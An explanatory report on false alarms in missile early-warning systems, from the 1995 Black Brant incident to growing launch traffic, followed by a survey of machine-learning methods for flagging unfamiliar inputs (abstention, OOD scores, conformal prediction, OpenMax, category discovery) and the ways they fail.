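On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the aurora. It had four stages, was larger than the rockets that usually flew from there, and rose to about 1,450 km, higher than an intercontinental missile normally flies. A Russian warning radar near Murmansk detected it.

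To the Russians, the rocket looked like it could be a Trident missile from an American submarine. A nuclear explosion high overhead might blind Russia's radars before a larger attack, even though one missile could not destroy its nuclear forces. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, officers concluded the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near the Arctic islands of Svalbard 24 minutes after launch.

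Norway had notified Russia and other countries in December, but the notice never got from Moscow to the radar crew. The sensor worked, but without the notice the crew had to compare the rocket with the classes they knew, and it closely resembled a submarine missile.

Specialists disagree about how close this came to disaster. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a missile attack conference, the final American stage, on the grounds that the alarm reached the president. Yeltsin's remark is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because the war in Chechnya was going badly and he had reason to want to appear in command. Geoffrey Forden, who studied the 1983 alarm, has argued that Russia's warning satellites probably helped by showing no launches from American missile fields. Orbital Radar lists two launches of such satellites in the summer of 1994. If Forden is right, data from a second kind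 of sensor reassured Moscow after the notice had failed to do so.

### Taiwan's alert of January 2024

On the afternoon of 9 January 2024, four days before Taiwan's presidential election, phones across the island sounded an air-raid alert. The English text warned of a missile flying over Taiwan, but the Chinese text correctly said that China had launched a satellite. The rocket was a Long March 2C carrying the Einstein Probe, an X-ray telescope.

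Foreign Minister Joseph Wu was holding a press conference for foreign journalists when the alert arrived, and he told them it concerned a satellite launch. The defense ministry apologized and explained that staff had failed to change the standard English wording. It defended the alert itself, saying the rocket had taken an unexpected path over southern Taiwan. The presidential office said it did not consider the launch an attempt to interfere in the election.

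Taiwan's military had identified the object correctly, but the message template used for the notification called it a missile. A system can recognize something and still report it under the wrong name, as with the mistyped events in SI 534-16. The error did little lasting harm because the public alert was separate from any decision to fire, and a minister could correct it immediately.

### Launch notices and their gaps

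Governments have several arrangements for announcing launches. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Russia inherited the agreement and said in 2023 that it would keep observing it. The more than 140 members of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002, are supposed to announce both ballistic missile and space launches in advance. China has not joined, but it has a separate launch-notification agreement with Russia. Authorities also warn pilots and ships away from areas where rocket stages may fall, and outsiders can use these warnings to estimate a rocket's path.

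The 1995 incident showed that a launch notice is useless until it reaches the people on shift. The United States and Russia agreed in 1998 to share warning data and later planned a joint center in Moscow, but the center never opened. Notices may also cover a window of days or weeks, because weather and faults delay launches. A crew that knows a rocket is coming must still work out which detection matches the notice. This is harder if the rocket strays from its announced path, as Taiwan said the Long March had.

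A notice also cannot prove what is on board. McDowell put a question mark after the payload's purpose for six of the 36 launches in the autumn lists. Most of the six were American military missions, including one on 16 October that he thought might have carried radar satellites. Governments with their own intelligence may know more, but a country hiding an orbital weapon could announce it as a satellite and give the correct time and path.

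### How more launches produce more false alarms

Suppose warning software mistakes one orbital launch in 200 for a missile threat. This rate is invented, but the same reasoning applies to any fixed rate. The expected number of false alarms rises in proportion to the number of launches, and the chance of at least one false alarm in n launches is 1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ.

| Year | Orbital launch attempts | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
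|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 2020 | 114 | 0.6 | 44% |
| 2025 | 329 | 1.6 | 81% |

To keep the number of false alarms in 2025 as low as in 1995, engineers would have had to cut the error rate to about one in 820. If the system also misread one in 1,000 re-entries, the 1,200 in 2025 would have caused about one more false alarm.

Launches are also more likely to coincide. If launches came at random times, one would follow another within an hour about 12 times a year at the 2025 rate, compared with less than once a year at the 1995 rate. The number of such pairs grows with the square of the launch rate. On 23 October 2026, four rockets reached orbit from New Zealand, California and two sites in China.

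Nobody outside the military can check whether actual false alarms have followed this pattern, because NORAD's published counts stop in 1983. Crews may have reduced their error rate faster than traffic has grown. Many launches are also repeats, such as Falcon 9s leaving the same few sites, which crews can learn to identify very reliably.

### How a weapon could hide in the traffic

Engineers could reduce these false alarms by training software to treat launches from known space centers as harmless, and the software would score very well on the usual measure, the share of launches it classifies correctly. If one orbital launch in 10,000 carried a weapon, software that called every launch harmless would be right 99.99 percent of the time. At the 2025 launch rate, it would run for about 30 years on average before making a mistake.

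Adding a useful clue does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose an unusually low path appears in 90 percent of weapon launches and 1 percent of satellite launches. When the software detects a low path, the chance that the rocket carries a weapon is

(0.9 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9%

Software designed to make as few mistakes as possible would still classify a launch with this clue as harmless, because it wrongly counts a missed weapon and a needless check as equally bad. At the 2025 rate, the clue would pick out only three or four launches a year, few enough for an analyst to examine each one.

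Satellite and missile launches can also share a site. Jonathan's Space Report lists two rockets that left Vandenberg, California, four minutes apart on 10 October 2026. One carried 21 communications satellites for the Space Development Agency. The other carried a Mk 21 re-entry vehicle, a type the United States uses for nuclear warheads, on a test flight to Kwajalein in the Pacific. A foreign crew that had learned to assume Vandenberg launches carry satellites would have misidentified the second. The direction of flight would have helped the crew tell them apart, because the satellites were headed for a near-polar orbit.

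A large surprise attack would still be easy to notice, as McNamara argued in 1967. Even at the 2025 rate, five unrelated launches within an hour would happen by chance only once in tens of thousands of years. But a country could place weapons in orbit one at a time over several months. Warning would then depend on noticing that one of thousands of maneuvering satellites had started to descend.

The Soviet weapon's descent before completing one orbit helped expose it, but the growth in traffic has also made that clue less reliable. McDowell's statistics now include a category for launches whose objects reached a marginal orbit and re-entered within one circuit. The 2025 count includes three Starship tests that flew nearly into orbit, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026). A short flight is still unusual for an ordinary satellite, but it has more harmless explanations than in the 1960s.

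### When the sensors change

Distribution shift can occur even if the rockets stay the same, because the sensors change. Albon reports that the last two Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites took part in an exercise in early September 2026 before the Space Force moved them to a graveyard orbit. They belonged to a series of 23 that had supplied infrared data since the early 1970s, including records of forest fires and volcanic eruptions.

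Analysts cannot directly compare those records with data from newer satellites. DSP scanned each place once every ten seconds, so a rocket stage that burned for a minute produced about six readings. A sensor that takes a reading every second would produce 60. If the plume dimmed for three seconds between stages, DSP could miss the change, while the faster sensor would record it. Software trained on DSP data might treat the dip as a sign of an unfamiliar rocket, even though only the sampling rate had changed.

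As satellites in low orbit move, their view of the same plume also changes, and so does the background, from sea to cloud to desert. A threshold that removes most false detections from a satellite in geostationary orbit may remove too many or too few detections from one closer to the Earth. These are expected engineering problems, and no public evidence shows that retiring DSP caused a missed launch. The military also had time to prepare, since the first geostationary SBIRS satellite went up in 2011 and both systems could record the same launches for years.

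Better sensors can create anomalies as well as resolve them. ESA notes that improved tracking has revealed smaller pieces of debris, some from unknown events. The US military gives unidentified objects temporary catalogue numbers from 70000 to 99999, which keeps them on record until someone can explain them.

In 2026 the permanent satellite catalogue numbers jumped from 69999 to 100000, as Jonathan's Space Report explained in August, but the standard format for sharing orbits had room for only five digits. A workaround replaces the first digit with a letter, but software that cannot read the new numbers may treat a catalogued satellite as unknown. No public report links this change to a false missile warning.

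Frequent satellite launches help engineers adjust to new sensors. Engineers usually know the rocket, site and liftoff time for each launch, so they can compare the sensor's readings with a known source. Long-range missile flights are much rarer. Jonathan's Space Report lists 21 launches to orbit for October 2026, but the only long-range missile flights it lists are the Vandenberg test and French and Russian submarine launches.

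## Machine-learning methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs, and how they fail

Software trained on past launches will eventually receive data from a kind of object absent from its training data. Ideally, it would pass that case to a person. The two main methods for this are abstention, where the software gives no classification if no known class is probable enough, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data. Most public experiments use photographs, so they are only an indirect guide to radar and infrared warning.

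### When a classifier should abstain

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should pass a case on. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If p is the probability of the likeliest class, then

expected cost of answering = 1 − p

expected cost of abstaining = c

Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − p > c, which means p < 1 − c.

If c is 0.2, the classifier should answer only when p is at least 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact value of p above that threshold makes no difference, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But the classifier still has to determine whether p reaches the threshold, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that these probabilities are difficult to estimate, especially with deep neural networks.

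Even perfect estimates would not reveal a new kind of object. Like the weights in a filter that tracks gliders with several models of motion, a classifier's probabilities compare only the options on its list. Suppose a parking meter accepts two equally common coins, with average weights of 4 and 6 grams. The weights of each coin follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 grams. The probability that a disc of x grams is the heavier coin is then

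P(heavier coin) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁴⁰⁻⁸ˣ)

The formula gives a worn 5-gram coin a 50 percent probability of being each type, so the meter abstains. If the mint issues a new 9-gram coin, it would have only a one in 79 trillion chance of being the lighter type under the formula, so the meter accepts it as the heavier type with near-certainty. Yet the heavier type averages 6 grams, and a real one would almost never weigh 9 grams, which is six standard deviations above that average.

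### Four scores for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors score how unfamiliar an input is and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Many of them use values that a neural network computes while classifying the input. The network first turns the input into a list of numbers called features, then uses these to calculate one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum.

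- **Highest softmax probability.** The detector flags an input if even the likeliest class has a low probability. This is Chow's test put to a new use.
- **Energy.** The detector adds up e raised to each logit and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. It flags high energy, which occurs when all the logits are small.
- **Distance in feature space.** Engineers record the average features of each known class and how much they normally vary. The detector then measures how far the new input lies from the nearest average, using the same d² as a radar gate.
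- **Density.** Engineers train a model to estimate how densely the training data cluster around any given point. The detector flags inputs where the density is low.

The coin meter shows how the scores differ. It gives the same probabilities as a network with logits of 20 − 4x for the lighter coin and 4x − 20 for the heavier one.

| Disc | Highest probability | Energy | Squared distance | Density |
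|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coin, 6 g | 99.97% | −4.0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Worn coin, 5 g | 50% | −0.7 | 4 | 0.11 |
| New coin, 9 g | Almost 100% | −16 | 36 | 0.000000006 |
| New coin, 6 g | 99.97% | −4.0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The probability and energy scores make the 9-gram coin look more familiar than an ordinary coin, while the distance and density scores easily flag it as unfamiliar. No score can flag a new coin that weighs 6 grams, because the meter measures only weight.

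Researchers usually grade detectors with two measures. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen new item as stranger than a randomly chosen known one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. FPR@95 is the share of new items the detector misses at the threshold where it wrongly flags 5 percent of known items. In warning terms this is a miss rate, but researchers call it a "false positive rate" because they count accepting an input as the positive result.

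### A guarantee against false alarms

Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Engineers set aside n known examples and score each one for strangeness. A new input then gets a p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of set-aside examples at least as strange) ÷ (n + 1)

With 99 examples, an input stranger than all of them has a p-value of 0.01. If the input comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking by strangeness. A detector that flags p-values of 0.01 or less will therefore flag at most 1 percent of inputs from that source.

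The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the old and new data is equally likely. If harmless rockets switch to a fuel with a different infrared signature, the new launches are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, and the false-alarm rate may rise far above 1 percent. The guarantee also does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses, so even a detector that assigned strangeness scores at random would satisfy it.

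*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) uses the loss of exchangeability as a warning signal. A network receives one old example and one new one and predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, it can be right only half the time. A running score starts at 1, rises by 46 percent after each correct prediction and falls by 46 percent after each wrong one. The system raises an alarm when the score reaches 100. Without a shift, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 percent. In tests with a simulated taxiing aircraft and a space robot, the method detected gradual changes up to 11 times faster than an earlier method.

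Even if every guess were correct, this alarm would need 13 new examples, two more than the 11 Soviet test flights Hughes could draw on in August 1967. Luo and colleagues did not design their method for sudden single events, and they argue that one sample cannot show whether the distribution has changed or something rare has happened.

### Features the classifier never needed

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that minor repairs cannot fix detectors based on ordinary classifiers. Logit scores measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, and distance scores measure whether the features are unusual, but neither measures the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution.

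In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy. When they tested whether the distance score could flag dogs as unfamiliar, its AUROC was 53.7 percent, barely better than guessing. The network had learned to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, which does not require the features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

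To test whether a better score could have helped, the researchers took networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained a second classifier on the networks' features for both known and new images. Training on the new images gave this classifier an unfair advantage, but it still could not fully separate the harder collections from the known images. A more complex classifier might do somewhat better than this simple linear one, but the result suggests that the features lacked some of the necessary information.

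When the researchers kept only the features that best separated known images from one new collection, the distance score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, but features that helped with one collection could make detection worse for another. This is a serious problem for missile warning because engineers would have to choose the features before knowing what the new weapon looked like.

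Across 14 networks, scores based on logits missed more than 60 percent of new images on average at the 5 percent threshold. The networks gave confident answers for many new images and often gave uncertain ones for known images containing several objects.

The usual remedies helped only partly. Some methods estimate the uncertainty in a network's parameters, but this uncertainty shrinks as known data accumulate, whether or not new objects exist. Decades of familiar launches could therefore make such a detector less sensitive to an unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues also trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else." It correctly classified bottles and cans as "something else" but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

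### The invisible gorilla

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which objects were harder to flag the less they resembled the training data. Researchers often assume the opposite. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes by players in white often failed to see someone in a black gorilla suit.

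The researchers trained networks to classify skin lesions, which are mostly reddish, using photographs without ink marks or color charts. They then tested whether OOD detectors would flag photographs with ink marks or color charts. One version of the distance score had a 31.5 percent higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, although black ink looks less like a lesion. The team labeled 11,355 images by color and tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks.

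Two further experiments suggest that resemblance to the lesion caused the difference. When the team recolored the same charts digitally, most methods still did better with lesion-like colors. The team also trained networks on chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and added small squares to the test images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. After the team darkened the hearts and retrained the networks, dark squares became easier to detect.

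On the real skin images, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based methods and 1.5 points for methods based on the network's output when the mark's color differed from the lesion's. The output-based methods were not better overall, because on color charts that resembled lesions, the best of them reached about 76 percent, while the best feature-based method reached 97 percent.

Anthony and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the way distance scores discount normal variation. The networks' features already varied widely along color-related directions, and a distance score, like a radar gate, gives less weight to differences along directions that normally vary widely. Removing the five most color-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods. Training on randomly recolored images had mixed results, and strong recoloring lowered the network's accuracy by 5.5 points.

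Missile warning could have a similar problem. A network that identifies rockets by their plumes might reliably flag an odd plume but often miss a cooler object gliding away from it. That is a guess based on medical and industrial images, but engineers could test it by adding simulated objects to recorded infrared data.

### Why density models prefer foreign data

Density models, which describe the data directly instead of relying on a classifier, can also fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs in their training data.

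One reason is that the densest point in a distribution may be far from where most examples lie. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all samples from a standard normal distribution lie about 32 units from the center. The density at the center is e⁵⁰⁰ times higher, but the surrounding region is so small that samples almost never land there. A density detector would rate an input at the center as perfectly familiar, although it would be unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) describes the shell where most samples lie as the typical set. Some newer detectors test whether an input belongs to this set, so they can flag inputs with unusually high or unusually low density.

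Li and colleagues see a deeper difficulty with density detectors, which flag readings that are rare among known objects even when new objects are less likely to produce them. In their example, a single measurement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 for known objects and 2 for new ones. If both kinds are equally common, a reading of x is e²ˣ⁻² times as likely to come from a new object as from a known one. A density detector flags a reading of −3 because it is very rare among known objects, but it is about 3,000 times more likely to come from a known object than from a new one. A reading of 2 is less rare among known objects, yet it is about seven times more likely to come from a new one. Calculating this ratio requires some idea of what new objects look like, which a density model of known objects does not provide.

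### What no detector can learn

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) starts from the finding that perfect detection is impossible in general if known and new objects can produce the same readings. A weapon coasting in orbit and a satellite on the same path may be an example, at least until the weapon fires its braking engine. A better algorithm could not tell them apart from identical readings, but adding another sensor might help.

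Garov and Chaudhuri also extend the "no free lunch" theorem to OOD detection. Such theorems show that no learning method works well on every possible problem. But detection can become learnable if the known and new data satisfy certain conditions, and several cases shown to be unlearnable become learnable under a weaker definition of learning. Useful detectors are therefore possible in theory, provided engineers can justify some assumption about how a new weapon would differ from familiar objects.

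### Tolerating change and flagging novelty

Warning software should tolerate covariate shift, such as a familiar rocket burning a new fuel, but flag semantic shift, such as a new kind of weapon. These goals can conflict, because training a network to ignore differences in brightness may also remove a clue that would have revealed the weapon.

Li and colleagues measured this conflict using outlier exposure, a method that trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images. It improved detection of new classes on most of their benchmarks, but accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10 percent.

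*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls for models that handle both kinds of shift and defines the goal as minimizing the sum of the two risks. For missile warning, engineers would have to give a missed weapon extra weight in that sum.

Another approach is to raise an alarm only when a shift in the data does harm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) describes a method that compares a model's error rate before and after it enters service. The method gives a warning when the evidence shows, at a chosen level of confidence, that the error rate has risen by more than a set tolerance. The paper criticizes conformal tests that react to any departure from the old data, including harmless ones. But its own method needs the true answer for at least some cases. Engineers can usually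 get it for satellite launches, so they could discover that the software was misreading a new rocket, but they might not get it for a surprise weapon until the attack.

A single OOD score also cannot reliably show which kind of shift has occurred. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that, under mild conditions, different new data distributions can produce identical score distributions. Their alternative adds noise to an input in stages, uses a trained model to remove it, and measures the differences in several ways at each stage. With ImageNet as the known data, a classifier using these measurements identified the type of unfamiliar data 62 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a classifier using all the older scores together. On a simpler collection, each classifier was correct about 71 percent of the time.

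Reaching 62 percent required labeled examples of every type, which nobody would have for a new weapon. Without labels, the method grouped only 48 percent of the ImageNet test data correctly. Such grouping could still help an analyst separate a batch of sensor faults from a batch of odd flights, but it would not identify the flights.

### The case for large pretrained models

Defenders of OOD detection reasonably reply to the cat-and-dog experiment that engineers no longer have to rely on a network that has learned only a few classes. Large models train on huge, varied datasets and learn many features that a narrow task would not require. Barkley and colleagues tested this idea in 59 combinations of model and task, covering images and text. They left each large model unchanged and fitted a small detector to its features, using known examples without class labels.

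In one difficult test, the known images came from 100 classes and the new ones from 10 other classes in a similar style. The detector reached an AUROC of 94.3 percent, close to that of models specially trained with labels. As the models grew, a simple distance score and a more complicated typicality score became almost equally good. Checking a text input with the typicality score took only about 5 milliseconds longer. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the quality of the features matters more than the choice of score.

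Li and colleagues accept that broad training helps, but found that it has limits. Even with the largest model they tested, which had learned from images collected across the internet, no score based on the model's features could bring the error down to 5 percent.

A harder benchmark from September 2026, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), supports their caution. It collects 655 images that earlier annotators had wrongly placed in one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of known images, every method missed at least 51 percent of the 655. The best detector built on an image classifier used a model with 7 billion parameters and missed 64.4 percent.

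These images are unusually hard because each had already fooled human annotators. For one leading model, the best detector's miss rate was 3.8 times as high as on an earlier benchmark. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how often detectors miss new objects in general, but it is more relevant to a weapon that closely resembles something harmless. The team also had trouble deciding which images were new. Of the 2,597 candidates, 962 belonged to a known class, and the annotators could not agree on a label for another 980.

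Combining models can also help. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) averaged the probabilities from an ordinary classifier and two versions of CLIP, a large model that matches images with text. The goal was to flag only new classes, so altered images of known classes counted as known. The combination outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks and coped better with altered images. However, CLIP alone was very poor at spotting new kinds of texture, and a much smaller network trained on textures did far better.

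The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that even very large models are still limited by their training data. This matters for warning systems because infrared and radar data differ from most images on the internet. A model may have learned from many drawings of hypersonic gliders but no infrared recordings of them.

### From a benchmark score to a day's work

A detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of 20,000 harmless events produces 1,000 false alarms. If the same data include one new weapon, the detector may miss it, and even if it flags the weapon, an analyst would have to find it among the false alarms. This problem can remain even when the AUROC is high. The table is calculated from the 94.3 percent result, assuming that the scores of known and new objects follow normal distributions with equal spread.

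| Harmless events flagged | False flags among 20,000 events | Chance of flagging the new weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 72% |
| 1% | 200 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 20% |

Whether 1,000 flags are too many depends on how quickly they arrive. If the 20,000 events are a year's worth of launches and re-entries, analysts would receive about three flags a day and could examine each one. If they are an hour's worth of raw sensor detections, analysts could not keep up. An OOD detector may therefore be more useful after software has combined raw detections into events, provided no earlier filter has discarded the weapon's detections.

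### A test on Russian satellites

Missile-warning data are secret, so outsiders have to study related problems. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reviews work with radar and laser scanners, whose data can be sparse and change with the viewing angle. The open test closest to missile warning uses public records of satellite orbits.

Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025), in *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, looked for unusual satellite behavior before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. They selected 2,544 Russian objects, excluding known debris, and described each orbit with six numbers. Four of the five detectors they compared were neural networks, including autoencoders, which compress data and flag whatever they cannot reconstruct well. The fifth was an isolation forest,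 an older method that splits the data at random and flags points that become isolated after few splits.

The researchers graded the detectors with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances misses against false flags. Their new autoencoder scored highest, at 0.764, just ahead of the isolation forest at 0.758. When they trained the detectors on three or five years of data instead of four, the isolation forest did better.

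These scores are a poor measure of how well the detectors find military activity because the researchers had no list of confirmed maneuvers. They counted a value as a true anomaly if a standard statistical formula placed it far outside the middle half of that satellite's values. A detector could get a perfect score by reproducing the formula, which doesn't require a neural network.

The study's main finding is that the share of flagged observations rose sharply.

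| Period | Observations flagged |
|---|---|
| February to August 2021 | 0.19% |
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 3.01% |
| The two years after the invasion | 27.83% |

Kurtenbach and colleagues interpret the rise in flags as a change in Russian space operations before and during the war, but ordinary changes in the orbits could also have produced it as the chosen model's training data grew older. Those data ended on 23 August 2021, so they included the whole first period but none of the second. An autoencoder usually reconstructs its training data better than later data. Flags jumped from 671 in August to 4,297 in September, the first full month after the training data ended, and kept rising.

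The statistical test shows that the difference between the first two periods is far too large to be chance, but not which of these explanations accounts for it. A comparison with satellites from countries that were not preparing for war would help, as would retraining the models every month.

The flags were also too numerous to serve as a warning on their own. There were 26,536 in the six months before the invasion, or about 144 a day. One group came mainly from SamSat-218D, a small satellite built by a Russian university for teaching and research. The number of orbits it completed each day rose rapidly around the time of the invasion. Air drag has this effect as it lowers a satellite's orbit, so SamSat-218D may simply have been falling out of orbit.

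## Labelling an object "unknown" versus discovering a new class

An OOD score measures how unusual an input is, but it does not sort unusual inputs into kinds. A parking meter might drop any disc that matches no coin on its list into a tray marked "unknown". An attendant who later sorts 300 of these discs into piles may find a new coin, even without knowing who minted it. Machine-learning researchers study flagging unknown inputs and grouping them into new classes as separate tasks, all of which start from labelled examples of the known classes.

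| Task | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | One input | A known class, or "unknown" |
| Novel class discovery | Many unlabelled inputs, all from new classes | Groups without names |
| Generalized category discovery | Many unlabelled inputs from known and new classes | A known class or an unnamed new group for each input |

*Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) defined the third task because novel class discovery requires someone to remove every familiar object first. Missile-warning data would also mix familiar objects with new ones. The survey *Category Discovery* (2025) lists seven further variants, including discovery from a stream of data and discovery in data that have changed.

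### How OpenMax makes room for "unknown"

An ordinary classifier divides all of its probability among the known classes. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, proposed OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class. OpenMax checks whether the network's raw scores across all the known classes are typical of the class the network chose. A photograph of a hammerhead shark usually also scores fairly high for other sharks and for whales, so an image that scores high for hammerheads but low for those animals is suspicious.

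1. For each class, engineers average the raw scores of the training examples that the network classified correctly.
2. They measure how far each of these examples lies from the average and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve used for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The curve describes how far a genuine member of the class can stray.
3. For a new input, OpenMax takes the ten highest-scoring classes and uses their curves to estimate the probability that the input lies too far out to belong.
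4. It moves a corresponding share of each class's score to "unknown," with smaller corrections for lower-ranked classes.
5. It converts the revised scores to probabilities. It rejects the input if "unknown" comes first or if the best probability is below a threshold.

Suppose a network that knows three rockets gives a plume raw scores of 8, 3 and 1. The softmax function makes the first rocket 99 percent likely. If the plume has an 80 percent probability of lying too far from that rocket's average, and OpenMax corrects only the top class, it moves 6.4 of the 8 points to "unknown." The probability of "unknown" is then

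e⁶·⁴ ÷ (e¹·⁶ + e³ + e¹ + e⁶·⁴) ≈ 96%

This example follows the paper's explanation in words, because the printed formula has the correction the wrong way round.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from 360 unseen classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look like nonsense to people but which networks classify confidently. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a softmax threshold did, or 4.3 percent of the 80,000 tested. Because the test included the fooling images, which OpenMax rejected very well, this figure does not show how much OpenMax improved results on real objects of new kinds.

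Bendale and Boult also found that OpenMax was unlikely to reject a close variant of a known class. This is a serious limitation for missile warning because engineers often build new weapons from old ones. The Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) used a version of the SS-9 missile, so its launch might have looked like that of a known missile.

### Better classifiers are often better at spotting new classes

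The quality of the classifier may matter more than a special method for rejecting unknowns. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained networks on some classes and tested whether they could flag others as unknown. On the standard benchmarks, accuracy on known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with how well the networks detected new ones, measured by AUROC. On the larger ImageNet collection, the correlation was 0.88 for new classes that resembled known ones and 0.63 for those that did not.

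The researchers then improved the simplest detector, which uses the highest softmax probability, by training the network for longer and on more varied versions of the images, among other changes. On a benchmark with 20 known classes and 180 new ones, AUROC rose from 57.7 to 82.7 percent. A leading specialized method reached 82.5 percent with similar improvements. Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks tend to have better-calibrated probabilities, which makes low confidence a more reliable sign of novelty.

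The correlation compares networks trained on the same task, so it need not conflict with the experiment in which an accurate network could barely flag dogs. Software could separate a few very different missiles almost perfectly and still miss a new one. Training it to separate many similar missiles might prepare it better.

How closely the new classes resembled the known ones affected AUROC more than the number of new classes did. On bird photographs, AUROC was 88.3 percent for species unlike the known ones and 79.3 percent for similar species. On ImageNet, choosing more similar new classes cut AUROC by five or six points, while testing on ten times as many new classes cut it by about 0.6 points.

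### How a clustering method finds new classes

Unlabelled objects can be grouped in many ways, such as by color, size or shape. *Learning to Discover Novel Visual Categories via Deep Transfer Clustering* (Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2019) uses labelled classes to teach a network which differences matter, then applies the network to new classes.

1. The researchers train a network to separate the labelled classes.
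2. They run it on the unlabelled images and use k-means clustering to place a center for each expected group. This method assigns each image to its nearest center, moves each center to the middle of its images, and repeats.
3. They use the distances to the centers to calculate each image's probability of belonging to each group.
4. They sharpen these probabilities by squaring them and dividing by the size of the group, which keeps large groups from absorbing small ones. They then rescale the results to add up to one.
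5. They adjust the network and the centers to bring the original probabilities closer to the sharpened ones, then repeat from step 3.

If an image has a 70 percent probability of belonging to one of two equally large groups, sharpening raises it to 84 percent, and sharpening it again raises it to 97 percent. In practice, training moves the probabilities only part of the way toward the sharpened values each time, but confidence can still grow without new evidence, so an early mistake may become fixed.

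In one test the network learned from labelled pictures of airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. The best version of the method grouped 87.5 percent of unlabelled pictures of dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks correctly, compared with 65.5 percent for k-means alone. It put some pictures of horses' heads with the dogs and some of trucks parked by the sea with the ships. A network trained on ImageNet photographs grouped pictures of house numbers poorly. Han and colleagues concluded that the method needs labelled and unlabelled data that are closely related.

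### Why the scores cannot be compared

Researchers usually score open-set recognition with AUROC, but discovery needs a different measure. A discovery method returns unnamed groups, so researchers match them one to one with the true classes, choosing the matching that classifies the most inputs correctly. Clustering accuracy is the share of inputs classified correctly under that matching.

Suppose 100 flights include 40 of one new weapon, 30 of another and 30 of known missiles. A system that labels exactly the 70 new flights "unknown" has a perfect AUROC. If "unknown" counts as a single group, that group can match only one of the two new weapons, so the clustering accuracy on the new flights is 40 out of 70, or 57 percent.

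Random guessing also scores differently on the two measures, with an AUROC of 50 percent but a clustering accuracy close to zero when there are 200 classes. Bendale and Boult used a third measure, the F-measure, which changes with the proportion of unknown inputs in the test. On the same collection of bird images, the 2021 study reported an AUROC of 79 to 88 percent, while the 2022 study grouped 48.7 percent of images from new species correctly. These figures do not show which system would be more useful to an analyst.

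### When nobody knows how many classes there are

Vaze and colleagues adapted k-means so that labelled examples stay in their own groups while unlabelled ones can join any group. The method correctly grouped 66.3 percent of images from new classes in a set of 100 ImageNet classes, but only 27.0 percent in a collection of dried-plant images.

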